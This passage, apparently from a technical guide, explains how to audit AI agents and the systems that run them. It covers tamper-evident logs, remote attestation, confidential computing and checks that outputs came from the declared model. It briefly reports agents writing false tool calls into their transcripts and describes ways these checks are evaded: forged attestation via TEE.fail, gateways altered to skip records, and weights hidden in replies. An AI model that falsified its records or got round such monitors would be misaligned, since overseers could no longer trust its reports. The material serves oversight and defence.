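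The whole system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per record and used 512 bytes, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The recorder therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, which is negligible beside a tool call. The paper mistakenly describes the totals, 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the added overhead. Finishing a batch takes about 30 milliseconds, mainly to build and sign the ledger entry, but a live system could do that in the background.

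The cost of using the ledger depends on how often the recorder writes to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation 100 entries required on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 records, assuming one record per second. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a *layer 2*, a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Records per ledger entry | Longest time without protection | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
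|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

An operator that logs 10,000 records a day, with 100 per entry, would pay about 23 cents a day on the layer 2 network. Fees on these networks fluctuate a lot, so these amounts are rough.

### What a public ledger adds

The main advantage that Bindschaedler and colleagues claim for a public ledger is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Even if the shop and the carrier had never discussed audit logs, the carrier could compare the shop's record with a hash that the shop can't change. With a conventional log, the carrier would have to trust the log's operator. The hash would also remain available if the shop went out of business.

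They argue for this advantage, but their experiments didn't compare the ledger with a signed log or timestamping service. Their argument also assumes that the log has one trusted operator. The ledger's advantage is smaller when witnesses spread that trust over several organisations.

The carrier and the shop still have to agree in advance which ledger account belongs to the shop's recorder. Otherwise, the shop could publish two logs from two accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a signed statement from the operator that names the account. Someone also has to preserve the records, because they can't be restored from the ledger. An operator can also delay publication, so someone has to watch for late hashes.

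Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that many operators don't need a blockchain. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. If two companies have already chosen an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The shop already has contracts with its main partners, a carrier and a payment company, so it makes sense to name the witnesses in those contracts. A ledger is more useful when agents from companies with no existing relationship deal with one another.

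### Integrity, truth and completeness

All these methods protect *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed the record since the recorder wrote it, but they don't show that the record was true when written. A hash chain would have preserved the false tool calls that some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts in July 2026. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 message in which Kelsey gave the same warning about his own method, that such logs work only if the machine writes true entries.

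A second account of the same events can expose false records that a hash chain misses. Dai and colleagues compared the 28 false records that had passed their hash-chain test with an outside recorder's log and found the falsehood in every one. The outside log also used a hash chain and public timestamps, so that nobody could change it undetected before the comparison.

A log that hasn't been altered may still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example. A company requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment that its agent sends. The agent's log is chained and signed, the signatures are valid, and it contains three such emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The signed log can't show whether the agent sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log dropped the entry, or a person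 used the same account.

Zhao also proves a general version of this point. An agent's log could contain the same approved emails for two months, even though the agent sent only those emails in the first month and also sent an unapproved one in the second. Because the entries are identical, the signatures and published hashes are valid in both months, and an auditor who sees only these records has to reach the same verdict for both. If she decides that the agent complied, she will be wrong about the second month. To confirm compliance, she needs evidence that would have revealed the extra email, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through.

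Proving a violation requires less evidence. If the mail gateway shows that the agent sent one email, and a complete list of approvals doesn't cover that email, the auditor can conclude that the agent broke the rule, even if other records are missing. Zhao's proof assumes that the gateway and the approval list are accurate and that neither the agent nor its team can control them. An auditor would have to check those assumptions separately.

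### Numbers, heartbeats and timestamps

A simple way to reveal some missing records is for the recorder to give each access a *sequence number* as soon as the request arrives. If a full disk prevents it from saving number 413, the next record it saves is number 414. The hash chain is still valid, because 414 links to the last record on the disk, but the auditor can see that 413 is missing. An access that never reached the recorder has no number, so it leaves no gap.

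A *heartbeat* is a record that the recorder writes at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. Without heartbeats, a failed recorder looks the same as an idle agent. If the recorder writes one every ten seconds, with the latest sequence number, a minute without heartbeats shows that it stopped working or lost its connection. At 512 bytes each, the 8,640 heartbeats in a day take up about 4.4 MB. Heartbeats can't reveal a connection that bypasses a working recorder.

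A *trusted timestamp* shows that a record existed by a certain time. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the shop sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. If the authority signed the hash of the refund record at 14:07 on 14 September, the shop can't have invented the record in October, after the customer complained. The timestamp doesn't prove that the refund took place at 14:06, because the shop could have written a false time a few seconds before requesting the signature. The shop also has to request timestamps promptly, because if it waits a week, it could have rewritten the record at any time that week.

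An operator can use all three and still miss an access that bypasses the recorder, so auditors need separate tests for missing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals for this reason. As future work, they suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it has loaded. An outsider could then check that nobody had replaced the gateway's software with a version that skips some records.

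## Verifying the software, weights and hardware that run the model

An access trail can be complete and unaltered even if someone has changed the system that runs the model. The shop's trail might correctly record a week of unusually generous refunds but not show that an employee had rewritten the agent's instructions the night before they began.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, had to explain a change of this kind in May 2025. Grok answers questions on the social network X. Its *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every message, shapes all its answers. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. Somebody changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.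 Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects.

Users noticed because the replies were so out of place, and they posted screenshots. A subtler change, such as a slight preference for one company's products, might have lasted for months. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but somebody had got around it. The company announced three controls:

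- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that anyone could review and comment on changes.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

xAI didn't name the person, give the altered wording or explain how the change got past the review. It had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change once before, in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls. The company also attributed a later answer that doubted the Holocaust's death toll to the May change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide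 into conversations*. Later in 2025, it reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Publishing the prompt helps outsiders follow official changes, but it doesn't show which prompt Grok is using. Someone could change the running copy without changing the one on GitHub. To detect that, an auditor needs evidence from the machines that run the model.

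### What an unauthorised change can touch

The system prompt is one of several parts that determine how the refund agent behaves and what its records contain.

| Part | Example of a change | Would the agent's transcript show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A retrained copy approves more refunds | No, if the copy keeps the old name |
| Serving code | The model server cuts off long messages | No |
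| Container image | A new image includes an altered software library | No |
| System prompt | A new sentence tells the agent to skip the carrier lookup | Only if the runtime stores the whole prompt |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model's word choices more random | Only if the runtime records the settings |
| Request routing | One request in ten goes to a cheaper model | Only if the server truthfully identifies the model |
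| Logging component | The gateway stops recording refunds above €50 | Perhaps, if the runtime keeps its own record |

The last change is especially serious because it removes the evidence an auditor would use to find the others. The shop should therefore check the gateway's software as strictly as the model's.

### Signed files and builds

The shop first needs an exact description of the system it has approved. A *manifest* lists each file with its hash. For the refund agent's model, it might look like this:

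```
weights-1.safetensors    7c2e…
weights-2.safetensors    04bd…
tokenizer.json           a910…
config.json              5be4…
sampling.json            d07f…
system-prompt.txt        38aa…
```

The person who approves the release signs the manifest, so a later change to any file, or to the list itself, causes a mismatch.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such manifests, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the weights, configuration and other files together, so combining the weights from one release with the settings from another causes a mismatch. The signature is in a separate file, so the operator doesn't have to repackage a large model to sign it. The accompanying software checks the signature and then recomputes the files' hashes,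 according to OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*.

The format works with ordinary signing keys and with Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. With Sigstore, a developer can use an existing account to get a short-lived certificate, so she doesn't have to protect a private key for years. Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models because the log prevents a publisher from secretly giving different users different versions. Anyone who checks the signature must specify whose signature they expect, because an intruder can also produce a valid signature under her own name.

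Container images also need a record that links them to their source code, because a person reviews the code but the server runs the image built from it. The build system can sign a statement that contains the source version and the image's hash. The shop's cluster can then refuse to start an image without a valid statement. This protects against someone who swaps the image after the build, but not against someone who controls the build system.

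The server should repeat the check each time it loads the model, since a file may change on the disk after the download. Suppose the weights take up 140 GB and the server can read and hash 2 GB a second:

140 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 70 seconds

That delay is minor for a server that runs for days. The server should hash the same bytes that it loads into memory, because somebody could replace the file between two reads.

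### Measured boot

The check at load time is only as reliable as the program that performs it. If an intruder replaces the model server with a version that skips the check, the new version can still log that every file matched. The operating system could check the model server, but an intruder could alter that too.

*Measured boot* starts with a small piece of code that the hardware protects against changes. Each stage of start-up hashes the next stage before running it and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds, as in a hash chain.

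Software can add a hash to the chip's value but can't set the value directly, and only a restart clears it. If an intruder has altered the operating system's kernel on the shop's model server, the boot loader sends the altered kernel's hash to the chip before the kernel starts. The kernel can't conceal the change afterwards, and the final value differs from the approved one.

Measured boot records the software that starts but doesn't block it. *Secure boot* blocks any boot stage that lacks a valid signature. Operators often use both.

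### One attestation exchange

The shop still has to learn the value from a machine it doesn't yet trust. *Remote attestation* solves this with a statement that the hardware signs and another machine checks.

Suppose the shop runs its model on a server that it rents from a cloud company. The model server runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a separate software environment whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the cloud company's own software can't read it. The weights on the disk are encrypted too, and the shop keeps the key on a key server in its own office. The exchange follows the general method in ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity agency:

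1. Challenge: The virtual machine asks for the key. The key server replies with a random number that it has never used before.
2. Measurement: The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. The processor prepares a report with the hash of the software that started, the processor's model and firmware version, the random number, and the new public key.
3. Signature: The processor signs the report with a private key that no software can read. The processor's maker has already signed the matching public key.
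4. Comparison: The key server checks both signatures and the random number. It then compares the software hash and firmware version with the shop's approved list.
5. Release: If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key. Only this virtual machine can decrypt it and load the model.

If somebody has altered the model server, the software hash doesn't match and the weights stay encrypted. The shop then has to investigate an outage, which is easier to notice than a subtle change in the agent's behaviour.

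The shop can protect its records in the same way by releasing the database credential only to an approved version of the recording gateway, so that an altered gateway can't open the orders database. The shop should also save each report with the run numbers it covers, so an investigator can later tell which software was in place when the agent read order 4417.

The random number in the first step prevents someone from reusing an old report after changing the software. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, found that the attestation in WhatsApp's AI system lacked a guarantee against such reuse and rated the flaw as high severity.

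The graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's calculations needs its own check, because the main processor's report doesn't cover the GPU's firmware. The virtual machine can request a signed report from the GPU and send it to the key server along with the main processor's report. WhatsApp's system at first had no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

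A shop that rents access to a model, instead of renting the server, can't set up this exchange by itself. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of such services, including 50 that proposed defences. None of the cryptographic or hardware methods that protect a customer against the provider works without the provider's cooperation. The problem is worse if the shop buys through a reseller, which could send the shop's requests to a different model from the one advertised.

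Signed model files don't help this customer much either. In another of his Internet-Drafts, Sharif points out that Sigstore protects stored files but not the answers a server produces. He claims that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a model version. The customer can ask for attestation in its contract, or test the outputs for evidence that the model has changed.

### Apple's public log of releases

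In the shop's exchange, the shop decides which software to approve, which doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the shop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, announced in 2024, that runs AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It lets outsiders inspect the approved versions of its software.

Apple publishes the measurements of every release in an append-only public log. Before an iPhone sends a request to the service, it obtains signed reports from several servers and checks that their measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If Apple gave one server special software to copy users' requests, iPhones would not send requests to that server unless Apple also put that version in the public log.

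Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. A release may therefore handle requests before anyone outside Apple can examine it, but Apple can't remove it from the log unnoticed. Once the software is published, researchers can compute the release's measurements and compare them with the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download the releases and run them on a Mac.

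The servers accept only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote shell for administrators. They delete a user's data after answering and have no general-purpose logging, only a fixed set of reviewed logs and metrics. This protects privacy but leaves no transcript for an investigator. If the shop ran its model on a system like this, it would need another component, such as the gateway, to record what the agent did.

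In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding AI tasks, including those in which the model uses tools. Apple doesn't make this hardware, so it has to rely on three other companies. The servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan, a Google security chip that helps protect the boot process. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions beyond ordinary attestation:

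- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system.
- For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent makers.

According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines. Apple said in June that it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer, with an updated security guide to follow later in the year. Its announcement therefore describes the intended system and is not evidence that every protection was working from the start.

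### WhatsApp's and Google's systems

Meta and Google have built similar systems. Meta's is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which handles AI features such as message summaries. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the system's confidentiality either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. The public record covers more than software. An August 2025 review by the security company NCC Group (2025) covered transparency proofs for the model's prompts as well as for machine images. A check like this could have exposed the change to Grok's prompt if Grok had been able to use only prompts already entered in a public log.

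*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on NCC Group's 100-person-day assessment of Private AI Compute, a Google system that extends the AI features of phones. The phone encrypts its request with a fixed public key, and a separate Google key store decrypts the request for a server only if the server has passed attestation. However, another Google service, Borg Prime, decides whether the server has passed.

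| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple processors; also Intel and NVIDIA since June 2026 | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | The user's app | Google's internal services |
| Public record | Software measurements and the software itself | Proofs for machine images and prompts | Hashes of the server programs |

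Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's design strongly protects against a single dishonest employee, but that Google itself could still expose users' data by having Borg Prime approve altered software. They consider some ability to do this unavoidable, because the company that designs the AI chips could add a hidden channel to them. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

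### Changes after start-up

A start-up measurement describes the software the machine loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the model server and changes its code in memory, the measurement stays the same. The confidential virtual machine blocks changes from the cloud company's software, but not from a program already running inside the virtual machine.

Operators can make such changes harder to make and limit how long they last. Apple's original servers don't allow new code to load after start-up, and its servers at Google regularly replace the programs that handle requests. The shop could similarly restart its model server every night and repeat the attestation. An intruder would then have to break in again each day, unless the flaw let her leave something on the disk that the new process would read.

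The measurement can also miss settings that the server reads after it starts. If Grok's servers had fetched their prompt from a database, the change on 14 May would not have altered any measured program. The shop should therefore build its system prompt into the measured image, or have the measured software accept only a prompt with a valid signature. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends more generally never trusting data outside the measurement. Trail of Bits had found that someone could inject code into WhatsApp's system through *environment variables*, settings that a program receives when it starts. This was one of 28 issues, eight of which were high-severity. According to heise online, Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch.

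Cloud companies may also add their own software to a customer's virtual machine. ANSSI warns that the report may not cover all of these layers, and that customers often can't control the firmware that starts the machine. The shop should ask which components the measurement leaves out, even if the product has "confidential" in its name.

Comparing the model's outputs with those of a trusted copy can reveal some changes that a start-up measurement misses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this comparison on a server isolated from those that answer users.

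### Approved software with faults

Attestation shows that a server runs the approved version of the software, but that version may be faulty. The coding agent SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its own records without having been modified, so an attestation report would have confirmed that the correct version was running despite the incomplete records.

The same is true of a harmful change that somebody has approved. If one manager at the shop can edit the refund prompt, approve it and sign the manifest, every later check will pass. The shop can require a second person's signature and keep old manifests, so that an auditor can compare the versions before and after the refunds increased. She can then see who approved each change, which xAI did not disclose to the public in Grok's case.

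### Physical access to the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted hardware in recent Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The researchers extracted secret keys that the hardware should have protected. They also produced a false Intel report with meaningless measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's GPU attestation also failed because it relies on confidential virtual machines running on the affected Intel and AMD processors.

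An altered model server could use a false report like this to pass the comparison in the shop's exchange. The key server would then release the key, and the shop's records would show a successful check.

The chipmakers consider physical attacks like this one out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position. AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigation, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), which adds that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent.

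ANSSI had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier. It considers confidential computing a useful extra layer of defence but not enough to protect against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who fear such an attack from their cloud company to choose a company they trust or use their own hardware with physical protection.

Apple's hardware ledger could reduce the danger from a processor compromised elsewhere. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation didn't check whether a processor belonged to Meta, so an attacker could have used any compromised AMD processor of the right type to impersonate the service. A list of approved machines would require the attacker to reach one of them.

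If the recording gateway is in the shop's own office, the shop's staff have the physical access that such an attack requires. An auditor who distrusts the shop should therefore give more weight to a report from a gateway in another company's data centre, provided that company has no interest in the dispute. The location matters much less if the concern is the refund agent itself, because the agent can't open a server and would have to find a flaw in the software.

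## Checking a model's outputs for signs of a changed system

Remote attestation misses some changes, and a company that rents access to a model can't set it up alone. Another source of evidence is *inference verification*, which means checking a model's outputs, or the intermediate values of its calculation, to see whether the declared model and settings produced them.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

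An auditor can run the prompt again on a trusted copy of the model and compare the two texts, but they will usually differ even if nobody has changed anything. A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word (unrelated to the access tokens that services check). At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the sampling software picks one partly at random. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so two runs with the same seed should in principle pick the same tokens.

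Rounding makes outputs harder to check because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU adds numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent to the same model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge because each token depends on the ones before it.

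Special software can make the arithmetic repeatable on one fixed setup, but it doesn't help a customer compare companies that use different GPUs and serving software.

### Replaying a response with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, keeps the texts from drifting apart by giving the checker the provider's own response. The provider supplies the prompt, the response, the seed and the sampling settings. The checker feeds the whole response through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which produces the scores at every position, and adds the random noise that the seed generates. At each position it then calculates how far the provider's token fell short of the token it would have chosen itself:

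gap = (score + *T* × noise) of the checker's token − (score + *T* × noise) of the provider's token

*T* is the temperature, which scales the randomness. If both sides choose the same token, the gap is zero.

Suppose the refund agent's model wrote "Your parcel was lost" at temperature 1. The numbers here are invented.

| Provider's token | Score + noise | Checker's token | Score + noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
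| Your | 14.20 + 0.31 = 14.51 | Your | 14.51 | 0 |
| parcel | 15.02 + 0.88 = 15.90 | parcel | 15.90 | 0 |
| was | 11.80 + 0.51 = 12.31 | is | 11.90 + 0.44 = 12.34 | 0.03 |
| lost | 13.10 + 0.20 = 13.30 | lost | 13.30 | 0 |

The third token differs, but the two candidates were almost tied, so rounding could explain it. The checker scores the fourth token as a continuation of "Your parcel was", the text the provider returned, so the mismatch doesn't affect the scores of later tokens. The average gap is 0.03 ÷ 4 = 0.0075.

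Suppose somebody has swapped in a different model, which wrote "Your parcel was delivered". The checker gives "delivered" a score of 9.70 + 0.50 = 10.20, which is 3.10 below the score for "lost". The average gap rises to 3.13 ÷ 4 = 0.78, about a hundred times its previous value.

Four tokens are still too few to tell whether the system has changed. The checker first runs the approved setup many times to learn how large the average gap can get from rounding alone, and sets its threshold above that. It also caps each gap so that one extreme value can't decide the result.

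In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when nothing was wrong. Many of the changes they tested involved *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and money. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, which quantized only the model's stored working values, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider doesn't need to compute or send anything extra. The checker needs a GPU, but reading a finished response is typically three to five times faster than generating one, and checking a random sample of responses is enough to find a change that affects them all.

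The method was less reliable when honest setups differed a lot. For a 30-billion-parameter model running on two kinds of GPU, the standard score couldn't distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The difference was detectable when the checker used the same hardware as the provider or gave more weight to rare large gaps. One widely used serving program also differed from another by about as much as the subtler quantization did. Karvonen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which differences count as noise.

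The checker also needs the model's weights, so an outsider can check a company that hosts a published model, but only the developer can check a closed model. Many providers don't let customers set the seed. A customer can avoid needing it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests.

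### Fingerprints of intermediate values

When a degraded model picks the same token as the original, Token-DiFR cannot detect the difference at that position. The model's *activations*, the intermediate values of its calculation, usually still differ slightly. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies the thousands of activations at a position by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared number, and sends the resulting short list of numbers with the response. The checker does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two lists. This method detected 4-bit weights within two to four tokens. Detecting the subtler quantization almost perfectly required sending less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same type of GPU, and up to 30 bytes per token in the hardest case with different types.

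Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep the largest activations instead, because rounding disturbs small values more. The provider does the following for every 32 new tokens:

1. It takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points.
3. It stores the polynomial's coefficients, which take up 258 bytes with one extra number. The complete activations would take up 262 KB.

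The checker runs the response through its own copy of the model and compares the largest values the copy produces with those from the polynomial. A computer stores each value as a few digits and a power of two. At the precision used in most of the tests, the checker rejects the response if more than 38 of the 128 powers of two differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests and raised no false alarms. Others have found it less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold fails on small changes such as quantization, and a 2026 comparison measured a detection rate of 82.59% against a wider set of attacks. Both groups propose rival methods, but they used changes that Ong and colleagues hadn't tuned their thresholds for.

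Neither kind of fingerprint shows how the provider chose its tokens. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and send matching fingerprints. This wouldn't save a company money, because it would still have to run the full model, but an employee who wants the refund agent to say something in particular might do it anyway.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

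A customer can also test the provider's service without seeing inside it, by comparing many of its answers with answers from a trusted source. Zhou and colleagues call the property to test *service integrity* and define it as a limit on the distance between the output distribution of the model the customer paid for and that of the system that answers. They also require the bill to be correct.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, estimate that distance by counting how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If *A* is the average count for two answers from the trusted model, *B* for two from the provider, and *C* for one from each, the distance is proportional to:

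*A* + *B* − 2*C*

Suppose two trusted answers share 12 tokens on average, two of the provider's answers share 14, and a mixed pair shares 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources ran the same model. To check whether the 6 could be chance, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least 6.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it flagged a typical real change about three times in four. It easily detected most swaps to a different model but was weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

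Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies in summer 2024, with a stricter limit on false alarms. They flagged 11, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One company's version was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. A flag doesn't show what the company changed or whether the answers got worse. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded one of the companies, whose versions all passed.

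A customer that rents a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with, but can save a few hundred answers on the day it approves the model, then repeat the prompts every week and compare the answers. This check would not detect that a provider had misdescribed the model from the start.

A dishonest provider might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns. For each prompt, it compares one answer from the provider with many, typically 100, from a local copy of the right model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test couldn't reliably detect a model with 8-bit weights.

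For an agent, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording. *AgentProv* (2026) presents a model with fixed situations and counts which tool it picks. Suppose that, for a missing parcel, the approved model contacts the carrier first in 90% of runs and refunds immediately in 10%, and the hosted model does so in 70% and 30%. The test adds the squared differences:

(0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.08

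A change like this would alter which servers the refund agent contacts, so the shop could also look for it in its access trail.

### Proofs and commitments

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret values in it. A provider could use one to show that it ran a particular closed model, and the customer could check the proof without the weights or a GPU.

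In zkLLM, a system by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), the provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that ties the provider to those weights without disclosing them. Producing the commitment took 986 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, but the provider has to do it only once. Each proof covered a 2,048-token input and took 803 seconds to produce and 3.95 seconds to check. (Ong and colleagues mistakenly give 803 seconds as the checking time.) A false proof has a negligible chance of passing. The customer still needs evidence that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, such as the developer's signature.

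Thirteen minutes per answer is far too slow for the refund agent. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, produces a proof in less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company called Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical, but it labelled its benchmarks as alpha results from a single GPU.

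*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) gives up complete proof for speed. The provider commits to the activations of every layer. The customer then picks some points, and the provider must reveal those values and prove that they match the commitment. The customer uses the published weights to recompute each value from its inputs. Because the provider commits before learning which points the customer will pick, it can't prepare correct values for those points alone.

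With LLaMA-2-13B, the provider needed 98.6 milliseconds after an answer that took about ten seconds to generate, and the customer needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The system detected 96.02% of the attacks in the researchers' own tests. It can miss a change because it checks only a sample. If the customer checks the altered layer with probability *p*, a fraction *r* of that layer's values is wrong, and the customer picks *k* of them, the chance of detection is at least:

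*p* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, that is 44%. If only one value in a thousand is wrong, it falls to 1%. The system also relies on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and destroy the secret numbers used to make them, because anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

| Method | Provider supplies | Checker needs | Main cost | Reported detection |
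|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Response, seed, sampling settings | Weights and a GPU | One pass through the model per response checked | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | Weights and a GPU | The same, plus up to 30 bytes per token | 4-bit weights within 2 to 4 tokens |
| TOPLOC | Largest activations | Weights and a GPU | One pass, plus about 8 bytes per token | 100% in its own tests, 82.59% in Baser and colleagues' |
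| Model equality testing | Ordinary answers | Trusted answers | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power |
| zkLLM | Commitment and proof | The commitment | 803 seconds per proof | 100% in Baser and colleagues' comparison |
| TensorCommitments | Commitments and chosen values | Weights, no GPU | About 0.1 seconds per answer | 96.02% |

The percentages are for different changes and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The shop's choice depends first on what its provider will supply. If the provider supplies nothing, the shop can use only model equality testing and temperature-zero spot checks.

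### Weights hidden in responses

Checking outputs also helps developers guard against theft of the model's weights. An intruder who controls a model server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, which an egress gateway would record as normal traffic to customers. A freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry about 17 bits of hidden data, but if each token has to match the sampling seed, there is rarely more than one acceptable choice.

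Rinberg and colleagues use replay to limit how fast an intruder can leak a model's weights. A separate server, between the model server and the outside world, logs every prompt, response and seed. An isolated checking server replays a random selection and flags tokens that differ from its own results in ways rounding is unlikely to explain. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one, which gives the company time to discover the intruder by other means.

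The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², but its introduction gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second, so an operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding how many people to assign to the alerts.

The limit also depends on the log. Rinberg and colleagues assume a tamper-evident log that records every message correctly. If one reply in ten left the server without an entry, nobody would replay those replies, and they could carry weights out at full speed. The design therefore blocks any outgoing message that has no matching prompt. It also assumes that the intruder can't predict which replies the checker will select and has no other way to send data out.

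### Two cases of unintended change

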